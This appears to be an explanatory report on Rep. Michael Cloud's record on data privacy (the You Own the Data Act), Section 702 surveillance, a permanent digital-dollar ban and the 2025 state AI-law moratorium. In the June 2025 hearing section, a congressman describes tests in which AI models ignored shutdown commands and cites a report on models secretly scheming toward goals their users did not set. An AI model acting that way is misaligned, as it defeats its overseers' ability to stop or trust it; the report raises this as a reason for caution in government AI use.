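In the findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *You Own the Data Act* (2026), Cloud argues that data belongs to users because they create it. Users would still own their data after selling or leasing it, whereas selling property usually transfers ownership. Ownership is also hard to assign when several people create the data together, as in a group chat. But the findings are not legally binding, and the rules that follow them are much like ordinary privacy law.

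The central rule would apply to online services and data brokers that have more than 100 million monthly users in the United States and earn significant revenue from user data. These companies could collect and share only the data they reasonably need to provide the service a person asked for or to prevent fraud, and making money from the data would never count as a need. They would have to get permission for tracking cookies, the small files that let companies follow people around the web, and offer the same service to people who refused.

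Users of the largest services could also ask who had received their data and have it corrected, deleted or supplied in a form they could take elsewhere. The company would have up to 90 days to comply and could not charge them. It would have to delete browsing histories and biometric data, such as face and voice recognition records, within 60 days of collecting them.

One clause contradicts the purpose stated in the bill's official title, which is to stop companies from requiring private data in exchange for services. Cloud describes the bill the same way in the Office of Rep. Michael Cloud's *Congressman Cloud Reintroduces the You Own the Data Act (YODA)* (2026), as does Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Under the clause, which covers default settings, a large company "may require" users to consent to the transfer of their data before they can use its service. The same wording appears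 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *You Own the Data Act* (2023).

The drafters probably left out the word "not." Other clauses would still restrict the largest services, but a company's lawyers would certainly cite this one. A committee could easily fix the wording. It has gone unchanged for three years, which suggests that few people have read the bill closely.

Cloud presents the bill as an extension of the Constitution. In his office's May 2026 *Newsletter*, he wrote that the rights to property and privacy protect people from unwarranted searches "not just from the government, but also from large corporations." This is wrong as a description of current law, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. It works better as an argument for passing a statute to restrain companies too.

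Cloud is closer to most Democrats than to his own party's leaders on the two disputes that have long held up a national privacy law: whether it should replace state laws and whether individuals can sue. His bill would leave state privacy laws in force and let individuals sue companies with at least $50 million in annual revenue, alongside enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Democrats have generally wanted a right to sue and a federal minimum that states could exceed. House Republicans proposed a privacy bill in 2026 that would replace state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, said that bill would override consumer protections "at the behest of Big Tech." Cloud's bill therefore has poor prospects in a committee that Republicans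 control.

The bill could affect how the largest companies train AI models, though it does not mention AI. A social network that wanted to train a chatbot on its users' private messages would have to show that this was reasonably necessary for the service the users had requested, or for "a related operational purpose." The company would surely argue that improving its products is such a purpose, and a court might agree. The rule would not apply to a small AI developer.

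### An app that asks for an address book

The bill's strictest rule would bar data brokers, and online services with more than 100 million users, from asking for a user's contacts unless both the user and the contacts had consented in writing.

Suppose a messaging app with 150 million users invites a new user, Ana, to upload her address book so that it can find her friends. Today she can agree with one tap, and the company receives the names and phone numbers of all 200 of her contacts, including people who have never used the app and may have avoided it on purpose. On Cloud's theory, Ana had no right to give away their information.

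Under YODA, the company would need written consent from Ana and her contacts before asking for her address book. It could hardly get the contacts' consent, because it doesn't know who they are until it has the address book. Ana could collect the consents herself, but few people would write to 200 acquaintances to join an app. It is also unclear whether she could share the details of 150 people who agreed if the other 50 did not answer. In practice, the rule would come close to banning large services from requesting address books.

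A court could award $100 to $750 for each violation. The company would risk at most $750 if its request to Ana counted as one violation, but $20,000 to $150,000 for her address book alone if each contact counted separately. The bill does not specify how to count violations, and the difference would be very large with millions of users. An app with five million users could go on asking for address books as before.

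Cloud has found a gap in consent-based privacy rules, because the person who taps "allow" is often not the person whose details the company gets. A more workable rule might let an app check for matches on the user's own phone but forbid it from keeping the details of people who have not signed up.

### Section 702 and warrants

The YODA bill would restrict companies. On government surveillance, Cloud's main fight has been over Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. When a foreign target writes to someone in Texas, the agencies get both sides of the conversation. The FBI can later search part of the collected material for an American's name or email address. Cloud wants to require agencies to get a warrant for Americans' communications.

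The intelligence agencies reply that they have already collected the material lawfully, so looking through it is not a new search. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told senators in 2023 that a warrant rule would amount to a ban in practice. Investigators often run these searches early, before they have the evidence a judge would require, and preparing a warrant application takes time they may not have. Some searches concern victims. If foreign hackers are attacking a hospital, the FBI may search for the hospital's name to warn it, and no judge could find probable cause that the hospital had committed a crime.

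Supporters of a warrant rule can point to a court opinion released in 2023 that described improper FBI searches for information about protesters and about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In April 2024 the House voted on an amendment that would have required warrants, with exceptions for emergencies, people who consented and some searches about cyberattacks. Those exceptions addressed much of the agencies' case, but not their worry about early leads. The amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years.

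The program therefore came up for renewal again in April 2026. Cloud told the television channel Newsmax that Congress should reject a "false choice" between security and civil liberties, according to a headline listed by LegiList. The House passed an extension that included a ban on a central bank digital currency, which Cloud had pushed for, but the Senate sent back a version without the ban. Cloud's office said in a newsletter that supporters of this "clean" extension had hoped to pass it in a nearly empty chamber, and that he and his allies forced a vote. He voted no, but the extension passed and kept the program running for another 45 days.

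Cloud said he opposed the extension because it contained neither the currency ban nor any other reform, so his vote alone does not show whether he would have accepted a renewal with the ban but no warrant rule. He listed the permanent currency ban, warrant protections and limits on the sale of data as his aims for the next round of talks.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have since gotten around this requirement by buying similar data from brokers. Cloud's questions about the ATF's cellphone data subscription were about this practice. YODA might reduce how much data is for sale, but it would not stop agencies from buying the rest.

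### A permanent ban on a digital dollar

A central bank digital currency would let people hold digital money issued by the central bank, whereas the money in an ordinary bank account is a debt owed by a commercial bank. The Federal Reserve has studied such a currency but has not issued one.

In 2026 Congress included a temporary ban on a central bank digital currency (CBDC) in a housing law, the 21st Century Road to Housing Act. The ban expires in 2030, and Cloud then introduced the Permanent CBDC Ban Act to remove the expiry date. The Office of Rep. Michael Cloud (2026) argued that a temporary ban "does more to signal a potential start date" than to prevent a digital currency. Supporters include Chip Roy and Keith Self, both Texas Republicans, and Byron Donalds of Florida. Self noted that the bill is one sentence long.

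Cloud supports the ban because, he says, a digital dollar would let officials track what people buy and give the unelected Federal Reserve too much power over their money. He calls a digital dollar "the ultimate tool of government surveillance and control."

The first fear is more justified under some designs than others. If the central bank kept every account, it could see every payment. But in a 2022 discussion paper, the Federal Reserve favored leaving accounts to private firms, which would have to check customers' identities. Banks and card companies already keep records of most purchases, and investigators can often obtain them with a subpoena. A digital dollar would therefore most affect the privacy of people who now pay in cash, which leaves no such record.

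The expiry date matters less than Cloud suggests. The end of a ban would not authorize the Federal Reserve to issue a digital currency, and its leaders have said they would not do so without approval from Congress. A later Congress could also repeal a permanent ban. Still, under the temporary ban, opponents of a digital dollar must pass another law to keep the ban in place after 2030. If the ban were permanent, supporters would have to pass a law to end it.

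### The AI moratorium

Cloud's most important votes on AI law were on President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. House Republicans had added the AI moratorium, which would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Its supporters wanted to spare companies differing state rules that might slow them in competition with China. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected that it would leave consumers unprotected, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

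Cloud voted for the bill when the House passed it on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Only two Republicans voted no.

The clause then ran into trouble in the Senate, where Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to save it. To satisfy Senate rules on budget bills, Cruz replaced the outright ban with a requirement that states refrain from regulating AI if they wanted a share of a $500 million AI fund. Texas had a direct stake because Governor Abbott had just signed a broad state AI law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called Cruz's plan "federal overreach," The Texas Tribune reported, and John Cornyn, the state's other US senator, worried about the plan's effect on the Texas law.

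On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The House approved the amended bill two days later, and Cloud voted for it again.

He supported the bill both with the moratorium and without it, which suggests that the clause did not decide his vote. The bill ran to more than 1,000 pages and covered taxes, border security, energy and Medicaid. In May a single switch from yes to no would have defeated it, so a Republican who disliked only the moratorium could not have voted no without defeating the president's main legislation. Some members didn't know the clause was there. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted yes, later admitted she hadn't known about it and said she would vote no if the moratorium came back to the House.

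Greene's threat shows that a Republican could object publicly while the Senate was still working on the bill. In his July 2025 *Newsletter*, Cloud said he had reviewed the Senate's last-minute changes, but he did not mention the moratorium. He praised the law for its tax cuts, border funding, missile defense and repeal of a $200 tax on gun silencers. His decision in YODA to leave state laws alone fits poorly with a ban on state AI rules, but it does not settle what he thought of the moratorium. A member can reasonably want states to protect privacy and still want one national policy on AI.

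### The June 2025 hearing

On June 5, 2025, two weeks after the first House vote, Cloud attended an Oversight Committee hearing on the government's use of AI. His only recorded word in the transcript, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), is "Yes," his vote to set aside a Democratic motion to subpoena Elon Musk. Republicans won that vote 21 to 19.

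His Republican colleagues disagreed about the moratorium. Clay Higgins of Louisiana defended it, pointing out that states could still pass AI laws even if they could not enforce them. Greene attacked it as a ten-year pause in federalism, and John McGuire of Virginia said that "somehow we missed" the clause. Eli Crane of Arizona asked the witnesses whether it bothered them that AI might destroy tens of millions of jobs. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania described tests in which AI models had ignored shutdown commands, and submitted a report on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its users did not give it. He wanted such problems solved before the government used AI in nuclear or national security.

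Eric Burlison, who had served on the AI Task Force with Cloud, promoted a bill to make it easier for agencies to buy commercial software. The House Oversight Committee's summary of the hearing, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), highlights Burlison and six other Republicans.

Cloud asked nothing at the hearing, but that proves little, since members often have several meetings at once and other Republicans who attended, including Jim Jordan, asked nothing either. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, testified that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency were combining sensitive federal databases and processing them with AI. He argued that keeping the records in separate agencies had limited the government's power over citizens. Cloud makes a similar argument about gun records, and he could support the department's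 search for waste while objecting to merging the data.

### Other AI legislation

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Only Burlison and Thomas Massie of Kentucky opposed it, so Cloud did not vote against it.

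A Congressional Record index from GovInfo that runs to mid-June 2026 lists no bills specifically about AI among those Cloud introduced or cosponsored that year. The closest is H.R. 1137, which he cosponsored in April. It would repeal a 2021 requirement for regulators to set a standard for technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and can prevent or limit driving. Opponents of the requirement see the technology as surveillance and say it could wrongly disable a car. Supporters point out that drunk-driving crashes kill more than 10,000 Americans a year. Cloud also cosponsored H.R. 7678, which would bar federal funding for state databases of gun owners.

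Several of his newsletters don't mention AI either. The May 2026 issue covered ports, data privacy and prediction markets, and the July issue covered defense spending, voter identification and the Smithsonian museums. Cloud is not known to have taken a position on the federal AI bills before Congress in December 2026.
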